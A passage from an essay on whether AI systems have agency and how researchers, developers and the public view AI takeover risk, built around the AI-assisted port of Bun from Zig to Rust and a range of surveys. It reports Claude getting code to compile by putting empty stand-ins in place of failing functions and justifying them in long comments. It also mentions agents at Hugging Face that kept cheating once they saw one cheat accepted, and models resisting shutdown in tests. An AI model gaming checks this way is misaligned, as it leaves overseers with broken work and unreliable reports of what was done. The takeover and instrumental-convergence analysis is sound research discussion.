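Sumner then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He ran a trial on three files before starting on the other 1,445. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the first copy's reasoning. Sumner's stated reason is that "the Claude that wrote the code wants the code to get accepted". An interpretationist can cite this as a strong example, because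 attributing a want to the system helped Sumner decide how to organise it. A sceptic can say that a model tends to continue whatever argument its prompt contains, and that this would justify the same arrangement.

Two minutes into the full run, the copies began to undo one another's work because each was using commands that affected shared files. Later Sumner asked for all the parts to compile, meaning that the Rust compiler would accept them as valid code. Claude made them compile by replacing the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, and it wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. This is a clear example of solving the stated task instead of the intended one. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and a few hours later the problem had gone.

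Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output and, when he found a fault, changing the instructions instead of repairing the code himself. The final requirement was passing Bun's own test suite, which makes more than a million checks. His team had written the suite in a third language, so it worked on the new version unchanged. When every test passed, he confirmed that the tests had really run, tried some commands by hand and merged the code. He estimates the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

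The port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. In one, a check also carried out a necessary step. Zig runs such checks in every version of the program, but Rust drops them from the version that users get, so the step was lost too. Another fault came from a temporary number that Claude had put in, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real one. No later phase did, so Bun could handle only about 270,000 file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects reached the limit.

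The new version also fixed 128 faults of the old one, and Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since June. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code. The port succeeded, but translation is close to the ideal job for an agent, because the old program specified exactly what the new one should do and the tests could check whether it did. People had already made most of the decisions and done much of the checking over the previous five years.

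### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor think that most knowledge work consists of deciding what to do, executing it, and delivering the result, which includes testing it and being accountable for it. They argue that agents have shortened the execution, but that people still do most of the deciding and delivering, which require a deep understanding of the program and the business.

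Their main evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. With agents, the developers wrote eight times as many lines of code but published only 30% more releases. This could happen if a team spends 26% of its time writing code and agents make that part eight times faster. The total time falls to 0.74 + 0.26 / 8 ≈ 0.77 of what it was, so the team can publish about 1 / 0.77 ≈ 1.3 times as much. In studies of how developers spend their time, coding takes between 9% and 61% of it, so 26% is plausible. But lines are a poor measure of work, since agents may write longer programs.

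Agents are starting to do work in the other layers too. In the Bun port, Claude wrote the guide, changed the workflows when Sumner asked, and reviewed every line. OpenAI reported in September that its agents had reached the level of a research "intern" and could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

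Evidence from Anthropic may be harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR examined the company's research in October 2026 and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, with no bottleneck in sight. Making half of a job instant only doubles its speed, so if AI alone had doubled the speed of the research, it must have sped up at least half of the work. However, the uncertainty range is 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check which parts of the work the agents took over. Running experiments also counts as execution, and AI research may involve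 more execution than ordinary software does.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents to make more decisions, but they argue that once everybody can delegate a decision, it no longer gives anyone an advantage, so people move on to harder ones. This fits the Bun port, in which Sumner made a few large choices and very few small ones. Their argument is hard to test, though, because it would fit almost any future in which somebody still decides something. A more testable version would predict how many hours of human attention a release takes. By Sumner's estimates, the port took one engineer 11 days instead of taking three engineers a year, which is a very large fall even if most of the decisions had been made in advance.

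Their argument about delivery is different because it depends only partly on what agents can do. They think current agents are too unreliable to ship important code that nobody understands, but also that society can choose to keep people accountable even if that changes. This view is part of their wider account of AI as a normal technology. A hospital, for example, might require a doctor's signature however good the machine is. The signature would be evidence of the hospital's rules, not of the machine's inability to decide.

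Osmani writes in *Own the Outer Loop* that agents have the capability to investigate, implement and test, while engineers keep the agency to decide, verify, approve and own the result. "Agency" here means authority and responsibility. This is sensible advice for running a team, but it doesn't show that agents lack goals, since a junior employee who may not approve anything still has them.

### Which limits have gone and which bear on agency

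Many of the limits that users reported a few years ago have disappeared. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the best models in March 2025 could reliably complete only tasks that take a person a few minutes, and gave this as the reason why models with superhuman test scores were not much help with people's daily work. Rewriting a large program in another language was notorious for taking a year or two. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate could turn into more than two years because colleagues kept adding features to the old version. After Bun was ported to Rust with AI, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto remarked that it could probably now be rewritten in any language its makers wanted within a week or two (quoted in Willison 2026).

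These limits receded fastest in work that software can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in other work. Anyone who argued in 2025 that language models lack agency because they can't finish an afternoon's work would now have to withdraw the argument. It was weak even then, because failing at a task doesn't show that a system has no goals.

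The guessing, the misread line of Zig and, at least in part, the empty stand-ins are also matters of competence. When it wrote the stand-ins, Claude either misunderstood what Sumner wanted or took the easy way to satisfy his literal request. Either way, its behaviour was directed at getting the code to compile, so the episode leaves unclear which goal it had but gives no reason to doubt that it had one.

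Losing track of a task counts against agency, because a system that forgets what it was doing is not pursuing it steadily. The temporary number in Bun is a small example, since one copy of Claude recorded an intention and no later copy acted on it. Such forgetting counts for less if we take the agent to be the model together with its notes, as in the comparison with *Memento*, because a program that stores the plan can keep that agent following it for days.

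The lack of standing projects seems more telling. Bun's team now has a program that feeds random input to Bun around the clock and sends any fault it finds to Claude, which writes a correction for people to review. The program keeps the search going, and if someone switched it off, no copy of Claude would start looking for faults by itself. This fits the view that the bare network is passive, but it is weak evidence about an agent that is already running, since the OpenAI agents kept up shared work that outlasted any one of them.

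The limit that practitioners mention most consistently is that agents depend on people to choose their goals. It is also the hardest to interpret, because developers sell agents that wait for instructions, so we would see this dependence even if the agents could choose. METR's judgment tasks suggest that they also choose badly, since none of the tests the agents designed was useful to the staff. But choosing badly shows a lack of competence rather than an inability to choose, and people also pursue goals that their colleagues consider a waste of time. Ordinary use can't show whether an agent would form a project of its own, because someone has nearly always given it a job. To find out, researchers would have to keep an agent running with tools, memory and a budget but no assignment, and see whether it chose a project and returned to it after an interruption.

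## What researchers, builders, users and the public believe about takeover

Someone who works every day with agents that make up settings and wait for instructions may find it hard to take an AI takeover seriously. People can dismiss the takeover narrative for different reasons. They may think that AI will never have goals of its own, that it will have them but people will stay in control, or that a takeover could happen but matters less than fraud or unemployment. These beliefs are treated as one in the common claim that the people who know AI best, because they study, build or use it, reject the takeover narrative. Surveys differ in which of these beliefs they measure. Even "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, can refer to extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*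 (2026).

### What worries researchers most

A large survey of AI researchers seems to support the claim. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey run at University College London from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about three quarters of them from people at universities and research organisations. In their own words, 3,718 people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. More people wrote about malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or jobs (7.1%).

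But the question asked for a single worry, so some of the other 97% may also think a takeover likely. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* shows a similar gap between believing in a risk and ranking it first. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The parallel is loose because these voters were choosing among all political issues, not only worries about AI. Still, the 6% alone would badly understate how many of them thought extinction likely.

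The result also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They put worries about alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified safety problems (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) into separate categories. Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most 12% of the answers, since one answer could belong to up to three categories. That is more than any single category received, although some of these answers had little to do with takeover. The researchers also split worries about how people use AI among several categories, and nearly 25% of the answers fell into at least one of them. Misuse is therefore still the more common worry, but by a factor of about two rather than three or more.

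Some respondents rejected the takeover narrative outright. One was not worried about "gone-rogue AI itself" but feared what people would do with much stupider systems. Another worried most that the public fails to see that current AI is only a set of statistical methods. The survey had no question about these views, so it doesn't show how many other respondents shared them.

About half of the survey's respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, but the term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry and 2% named hype. Among those who didn't, the figures were 1% and 10%. Some researchers may therefore be unworried because they expect AI to remain limited, not because they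 think a very capable AI would have no goals.

O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Both surveys came before the mathematical proofs of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### The odds researchers give

Researchers look much more worried when asked for a probability. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals. It asked how likely they thought advances in AI were to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public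 Event* (2026).

The mean is far above the median because some answers were very high. If the lower half of the answers averaged 2%, for example, the upper half must have averaged about 30%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Most of these researchers thought catastrophe was unlikely, but their answers show that the group as a whole did not reject the possibility.

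Several researchers objected to the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, who read the questions and declined to take part. Dietterich thought many of them were written from the perspective of someone already worried about existential risk. Some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He said almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

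The question about extinction or disempowerment did not include this assumption, so that part of the objection does not apply to the 5%. His doubt that most respondents analysed the risk carefully before writing down a number still applies, and nobody asked them to justify it. Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers consider extinction a real concern. That seems right, as long as we read the 5% as a report of how worried researchers are and not as a measurement of the risk.

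Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. The wording covers an AI that pursues its own goals and takes control, but also a government that uses AI to rule permanently and a terrorist who uses it to make a virus. The 5% estimate therefore includes more than AI takeover, which most respondents presumably considered less likely than that.

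Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question more than two years later, and the average answer before the event was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the self-selected audience among the likely reasons for that figure. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey and suspects that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard. The London survey has the same weakness, since fewer than one in ten invitees completed it.

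*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose the three risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%), followed by the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). An even spread would have given each risk 12.5% (3 / 24), so no risk dominated. AI with goals of its own is not among these five, though dangerous capabilities could contribute to a takeover. An expert who expects a takeover in 2035 would also have had no reason to choose AI with its own goals, because the survey covered only risks up to 2030.

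### Tools without goals or agents with drives

These surveys asked about harm and left aside whether AI would have goals. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about both. The 111 respondents were mostly academics, together with some people from industry and some AI safety researchers. Their shares of agreement with the main statements were:

| Statement | Agreed |
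|---|---|
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% |
| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 51% |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% |
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% |

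Field finds two outlooks in the answers. Some people see AI as a controllable tool and compare it to other software. They tend to think that we can switch it off, that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated and that developers should build AGI soon. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They think of future systems as more like a new species than a tool, expect them to develop drives such as self-preservation, and want more caution.

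The two outlooks are tendencies, and some experts share parts of both. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements (77 + 43 − 100). It is reasonable to hold both views, because someone can find the headlines overblown and still want researchers to work on the problem. Dividing experts into believers and deniers would misclassify these people. The average response to the statement about tools was 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, almost exactly in the middle.

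Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Of those who knew it, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents who knew more about it were also less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

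Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence. Field's experiment gives some reason to doubt that ignorance is the main cause of scepticism. Each respondent read one of four texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk, and their views hardly changed whichever text they read. One short text is a weak test, but it should have had some effect if the sceptics had never come across the argument.

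In their written comments, some experts based their view on what language models are. One respondent called the models "non-agential" and wrote that they have no intrinsic motivations. Another thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models. These two respondents may agree about today's systems.

### Application developers and the staff of leading laboratories

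The claim is hardest to check for builders. In Field's survey, people from industry leaned slightly towards seeing AI as a tool without goals, with an average of 3.50 compared with 3.09 for academics. But all of Field's averages for industry are multiples of one fourteenth, so the group was probably just 14 people, and chance could easily produce a difference of this size (the standard error is about 0.3). The same group leaned slightly towards expecting self-preservation drives to emerge.

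The London survey reached many more people in companies. These respondents were more likely than academics to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, and more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7% against 4%). This fits the idea that practitioners find the fears exaggerated, but Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in academia.

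Neither survey separates people who build products on somebody else's model from people who train the most capable models, so neither gives a figure for what application developers believe about takeover. Anyone who says these developers reject the idea is relying on impressions. The two groups have very different experience. A developer who connects a model to a payroll system learns a lot about how it fails on payroll, but doesn't see how training shaped it or what the next model can do. Staff at a leading laboratory may see both, and they hear early about incidents such as the one at Hugging Face.

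Several people at the leading laboratories have publicly said the opposite. Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI for more than two years, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that made modern AI possible and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

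A few statements can't show what most staff think. Frightened employees have a reason to resign publicly or post a warning, while colleagues who consider the danger remote have little reason to say so. Coxon's claim about his colleagues is also second-hand. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction, but writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon can presumably testify to thinking that is common, though not universal, at the two companies. Marcus adds that OpenAI's chief scientist has said something similar.

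Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, disagreed with them, writing in 2023 that the chance of such a catastrophe was below 1%. Still, AI builders as a group do not reject the takeover narrative, though a survey of laboratory staff would be needed to find out whether most of them are worried.

### What the sceptics object to

The best-known sceptics of 2026 disagree with the warnings for different reasons. Marcus does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world, or that they will be anytime soon. He says they are not yet superintelligent, though he expects they eventually will be. He spends more effort arguing that even a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone would need a way to do it, and he has never seen anybody explain with any sophistication how it would. He considers this the weak part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by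 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and thinks people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know little about war.

In his headline, Marcus denies only that AI will kill all humans by 2030. This doesn't rule out a takeover, because an AI could take control and leave most people alive. He also warned in October that AI would cost lives and that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. One of his complaints about predictions of doom is that they attract investors and so make the AI companies richer and more powerful.

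In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objects to the authority of the people giving the warnings. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate. It can draw on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and it presents its engineers as men so brilliant that only they can understand what they have made. Journalists then assume that the makers of a technology must know best. Ball says the real counter-argument is about this framing, not the probabilities. If he is right, we should give less weight to Hubinger's 10% estimate, but we would still need other evidence of what AI systems will do.

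Narayanan and Kapoor, who studied why agents have not replaced software engineers, base their objection on how societies adopt technology. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, as opposed to a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly, and they think this leaves time to find and correct faults. They argue that a system that took its instructions disastrously literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. O'Donovan and colleagues borrow the phrase when they conclude that most researchers see AI as normal. The researchers' worries about misuse fit that view, but they would also fit the view of someone who expects AI to become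 dangerous by itself later on.

A fourth reason comes from Franzen (2026), a technology journalist who has been a fan of generative AI since first trying ChatGPT in late 2022. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen says he believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. If it did not, he believes people could fight back with the help of other AIs on their side. He worries more about people using AI to hurt other people. His argument depends on AI having values or goals.

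Of these four, only Marcus denies outright that current machines are trying to take over, and he also argues that they could not wipe us out even if they tried. None of the four relies mainly on the argument that language models only match patterns. People therefore misread sceptics like these when they cite them as evidence against AI agency, which is mostly not what they argued about.

### What the public says

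The American public is more worried than the claim implies, although how worried depends heavily on the question asked. On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* reported that 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same month, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported a sharp difference in worry between political groups. Franzen cites a third poll, by Blue Rose Research.

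| Poll | Date and sample | Question in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Blue Rose Research, in Franzen | 9 September 2026; about 2,300 responses | Is advanced AI likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually? | 64% very or somewhat likely |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
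| YouGov | September 2026; US liberals and conservatives | Are you concerned about AI causing the end of humanity? | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

Part of the difference between 27% and 64% probably comes from the wording, since something can threaten survival without causing extinction. Part may come from the news, as Coxon resigned the day before the date on the Blue Rose results, and Franzen quotes a Bloomberg journalist who saw a year's worth of change in attitudes in one week. Blue Rose is also aligned with the Democrats, and a think tank has criticised its AI polls for leading questions.

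"Concerned" is an even weaker word, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% could sensibly be somewhat concerned, as most people are about a house fire. Poll results also change when people can say they don't know. The survey researcher Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours that about a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some questions about AI when it is offered. In Quinnipiac's question on survival, about 98% chose one of the four levels of concern, so the 73% may include people with no firm opinion.

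On the poll's most useful question for the takeover narrative, 52% of adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The researchers in the London survey also considered human misuse the greater concern. But a third of adults is still a large minority, and those more concerned about misuse may worry about both.

### Whether regular users are less afraid

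Most Americans have now used AI, so these polls also provide some evidence about users. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026 in which 27% of 1,397 adults said they had never used it. If that share was the same in September, 73 in every 100 adults were users. Even if all 27 non-users were among the 73 adults concerned about human survival, the other 46 concerned adults would be users, so at least 63% of users were concerned (46 / 73).

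The same calculation works for people who use AI weekly. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey from 14 to 18 May in which 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week. Even if all the others were concerned, at least 58% of weekly users would be too ((73 − 35) / 65). These figures combine different polls, so they could be off by several points, but they make it unlikely that ordinary users generally dismiss the danger. However, if adults in general resemble the voters in Jain's poll, at most 37% of users consider extinction likely (27 / 73).

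In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 16% of adults used AI almost every day, and all of them could belong to the quarter of the population that is unconcerned. The published totals for concern about survival combine users and non-users, so they can't show whether frequent users fear takeover less.

Annenberg's survey comes closest, because it divides its results by use. From 16 June to 19 July 2026, it asked 1,320 adults what impact they thought AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected a negative impact, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users, who used it many times a month or almost every day. The difference between non-users and heavy users is too large to be due to chance. Heavy users were as likely to expect a positive impact (29%) as a negative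 one.

Their optimism also depended on the subject. Only 31% of heavy users expected AI to harm education, compared with 49% of non-users. But 57% of heavy users expected it to harm employment and 69% expected it to harm privacy, almost the same as among non-users (58% and 68%). This suggests that using AI does not make people less worried about it in general. Heavy users seem to be more hopeful where they can see a benefit for themselves, but just as worried as non-users about harms they cannot observe by using a chatbot. A takeover would be one of those harms, but Annenberg did not ask about it.

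The comparison can't show that use changes people's minds either, because people who dislike AI avoid it. Annenberg could have looked into this, because 1,241 of the respondents had also answered in February and March. If those who started using AI between the surveys had become more hopeful than the rest, that would be better evidence that use makes a difference. The published results give the change only for everyone together, not separately for new users.

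Politics seems to affect whether people fear that AI will end humanity. According to YouGov, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). Experience with chatbots probably doesn't explain the difference, because Annenberg's survey found that 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were heavy users of AI, although Democrats and liberals are not the same group.

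Worry about AI did not fade as its use spread. The Pew Research Center found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021 but the same as in 2023. Weekly use of language models rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026, according to Rainie and Anderson. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own lives rose from 44% to 55% in the year to March 2026, as more people used it for research. Frightening news could have outweighed a calming effect of using AI, but these trends provide no evidence of such an effect.

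### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

The oldest example, ELIZA, suggests that using a program can make people more likely to think of it as something with a mind. The claim about users usually assumes the opposite, that people who use a language model for long enough see through it and stop thinking of it this way. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. The program could play a psychotherapist by looking for key words in what the user typed and turning the sentence back into a question. If someone typed "I am unhappy", it might ask how long they had been unhappy. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began to talk to it and soon asked him to leave the room.

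Her request may not show that she thought the program understood her, since people who write diaries also want privacy and don't think the diary understands them. But Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people confided in such a simple program, and the tendency to credit a computer with more understanding than it has became known as the ELIZA effect. A few researchers in the London survey (0.5% of the answers) named this effect, or something like it, as their greatest worry about AI.

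In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, most US adults attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT, and people who used it more often tended to attribute more. We would expect the opposite if using ChatGPT taught people that it isn't conscious. But this is a correlation in a sample of about 300 people, and those who find ChatGPT lifelike may enjoy using it more. The result also doesn't show whether frequent users think ChatGPT wants anything.

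Rainie and Anderson found that 22% of language model users had felt manipulated. Some may have meant that the chatbot was trying to influence them, which would credit it with an aim. Others may have been thinking of the company that made it, or only of the chatbot's flattery.

People who see a mind in AI do not seem more likely to fear it. In Field's survey, 57% of the experts agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that we should care about. They were about as likely as the other experts to expect self-preservation drives or to worry about catastrophe. Among the public, frequent users tended to attribute more consciousness to ChatGPT in one survey and to be more hopeful about AI in another. The samples and years differ, but if both patterns hold, frequent users may be hopeful because they like what AI does for them, not because they have concluded that it has no mind.

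## Whether doubts about agency or everyday experience answer the takeover argument

In a conversation recorded in January 2025, the mathematician Timothy Gowers argued against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicts that superhuman AI will kill everyone. Gowers objected that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He no longer relies on that argument. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he says he now thinks nearly all his objections were "layer-1 arguments", the kind that come to mind straight away and that people who know the subject answered long ago. He is still very unsure how large the risk is, but he thinks that anyone who dismisses it should know the standard answers and have a reply to them.

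### Three chances multiplied together

Gowers splits the risk of extinction into three chances: that AI has wants, that these include killing us, and that it could succeed. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, writes this as

P(doom) = P(W) · P(K | W) · P(A | K, W)

W stands for AI having wants, K for those wants including our deaths, and A for AI being powerful enough to succeed. The bar means "given". If we invent probabilities of 100%, 20% and 25%, the risk is 5%, and halving any one of them halves the risk. The formula leaves out deaths that no AI wanted, such as those from a virus that a terrorist designed with AI's help.

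*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI far more capable than people. It argues that such AI is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way and very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that building it would then be lethally dangerous. If each of these three steps had a 90% chance, the product would be about 73% (0.9³).

Gowers puts the chance that AI has wants at "basically 100%". By a want he means only "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", with the aims coming from training. Cheung compares this to saying a cat wants to come in because it is scratching at the door. Gowers thinks the Hugging Face incident and others like it have shown beyond reasonable doubt that AI can have wants of the kind people worried about.

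This definition is close to interpretationism and to the thinnest sense of agency. It doesn't require consciousness, a body that can fall apart, or goals that originated in the system itself. Keshet may be right that nobody can blame a language model for what it does, but the model could still shut down a power grid. Calling the system a pattern matcher doesn't remove much of the danger either, because a system with the right tools could harm people by continuing a story about an AI seizing control and acting it out.

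*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) lists four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research that would make it so. Powerful AI might have goals that don't threaten us, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals do. The list doesn't include AI lacking a mind, because that would save us only if it also made the AI weak or harmless.

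Still, Gowers reaches 100% by using an undemanding sense of "want". In that sense AlphaZero wants to win at chess, yet it is no threat to anyone. A takeover would require wants that last through a long plan, whereas most of Vaid's agents switched from honest work to cheating after seeing one cheat accepted. Doubts about agency therefore matter to the takeover argument when they are doubts about whether an AI would want something harmful for long enough to achieve it. Such doubts can justify a lower estimate of the risk, but one can't use them to rule it out without looking at how the systems behave.

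Gowers's definition also leaves open what a system wants. Cheung reasons that a model trained with a reward becomes very good at getting the reward, and so wants it. Alexander Turner, who set out in 2019 to prove that instrumental convergence exists, now rejects this way of thinking. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he writes that reward doesn't specify a goal and only "chisels circuits into the AI". In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests with keys, and it learned to want keys. In places with plenty of keys, it went on collecting them and ignored the chests. By Gowers's definition it certainly wanted something, but the researchers could not have worked out what from the reward alone.

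### From useful power to catastrophic power

Few people think developers will give an AI the goal of harming humanity. Those who expect an AI to have harmful goals anyway usually cite instrumental convergence. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the argument, some subgoals are useful for so many different goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people run together three claims of very different strength:

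1. Power would help agents to reach many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. Many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The takeover argument depends on the last claim, but the usual arguments mostly support the first. Thorstad points out that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI would have to care very little about such things to accept the end of human control in order to achieve its other goals.

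A slightly wrong goal would not be enough for the takeover argument. An AI that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea would have a wrong goal in the strict sense, but nobody would need to worry. Thorstad describes two ways a goal could be wrong enough. The AI might treat human disempowerment as far less bad than it is, or value something else so much that a feasible amount of it would outweigh even a large loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it counts disempowerment as a loss of 1,000 and each new factory as a gain of 1. It would then disempower us to gain 1,001 factories, even though it counts our disempowerment as a thousand times worse than going without one factory.

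Thorstad doubts that current training produces anything so extreme. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent AI, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, that gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would consider this, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons. But that is evidence only of what the model says, which can differ from what a model does. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment did not work harder for outcomes they said they preferred, and the agents at Hugging Face recognised that they were cheating but continued. Thorstad's wider point is sounder. Many of the examples of badly wrong goals come from simple agents in simple games, whereas a model trained on nearly all of human writing has had far more chances to learn what people mean.

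Goals can also be strange without being dangerous. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. It might, for example, have an attachment that no person shares and still obey whenever disobedience could do great damage. Developers would then need to get its behaviour right only in those situations, but they can't safely create many of them for testing.

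### Whether instrumental convergence predicts anything

*Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) makes a more basic objection, which doesn't depend on whether AI has a mind. Arepo argues that people have used the term "instrumental convergence" in too many ways for it to have made any clear prediction, and suspects that nobody can repair the definition. In Arepo's view, even the best reading predicts AI behaviour worse than a good general model should. Arepo also classes the idea with other sweeping predictions made before there was evidence, and says such predictions have a very low success rate. Forecasts of AI takeover still rely heavily on it, according to Arepo, who acknowledges not being an expert and reports 200 to 300 hours of recent study of AI safety.

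The shutdown tests suggest that Arepo is right about the general thesis. The commenter who defended the thesis there thought it fitted both the models' resistance and their compliance with a firmer instruction. If it fits both results, neither is evidence for it. The phrase "a wide range of goals" doesn't specify which goals a model has, how much weight each one carries, or how much the extra power would help, and we would need to know all three to predict what the model will do.

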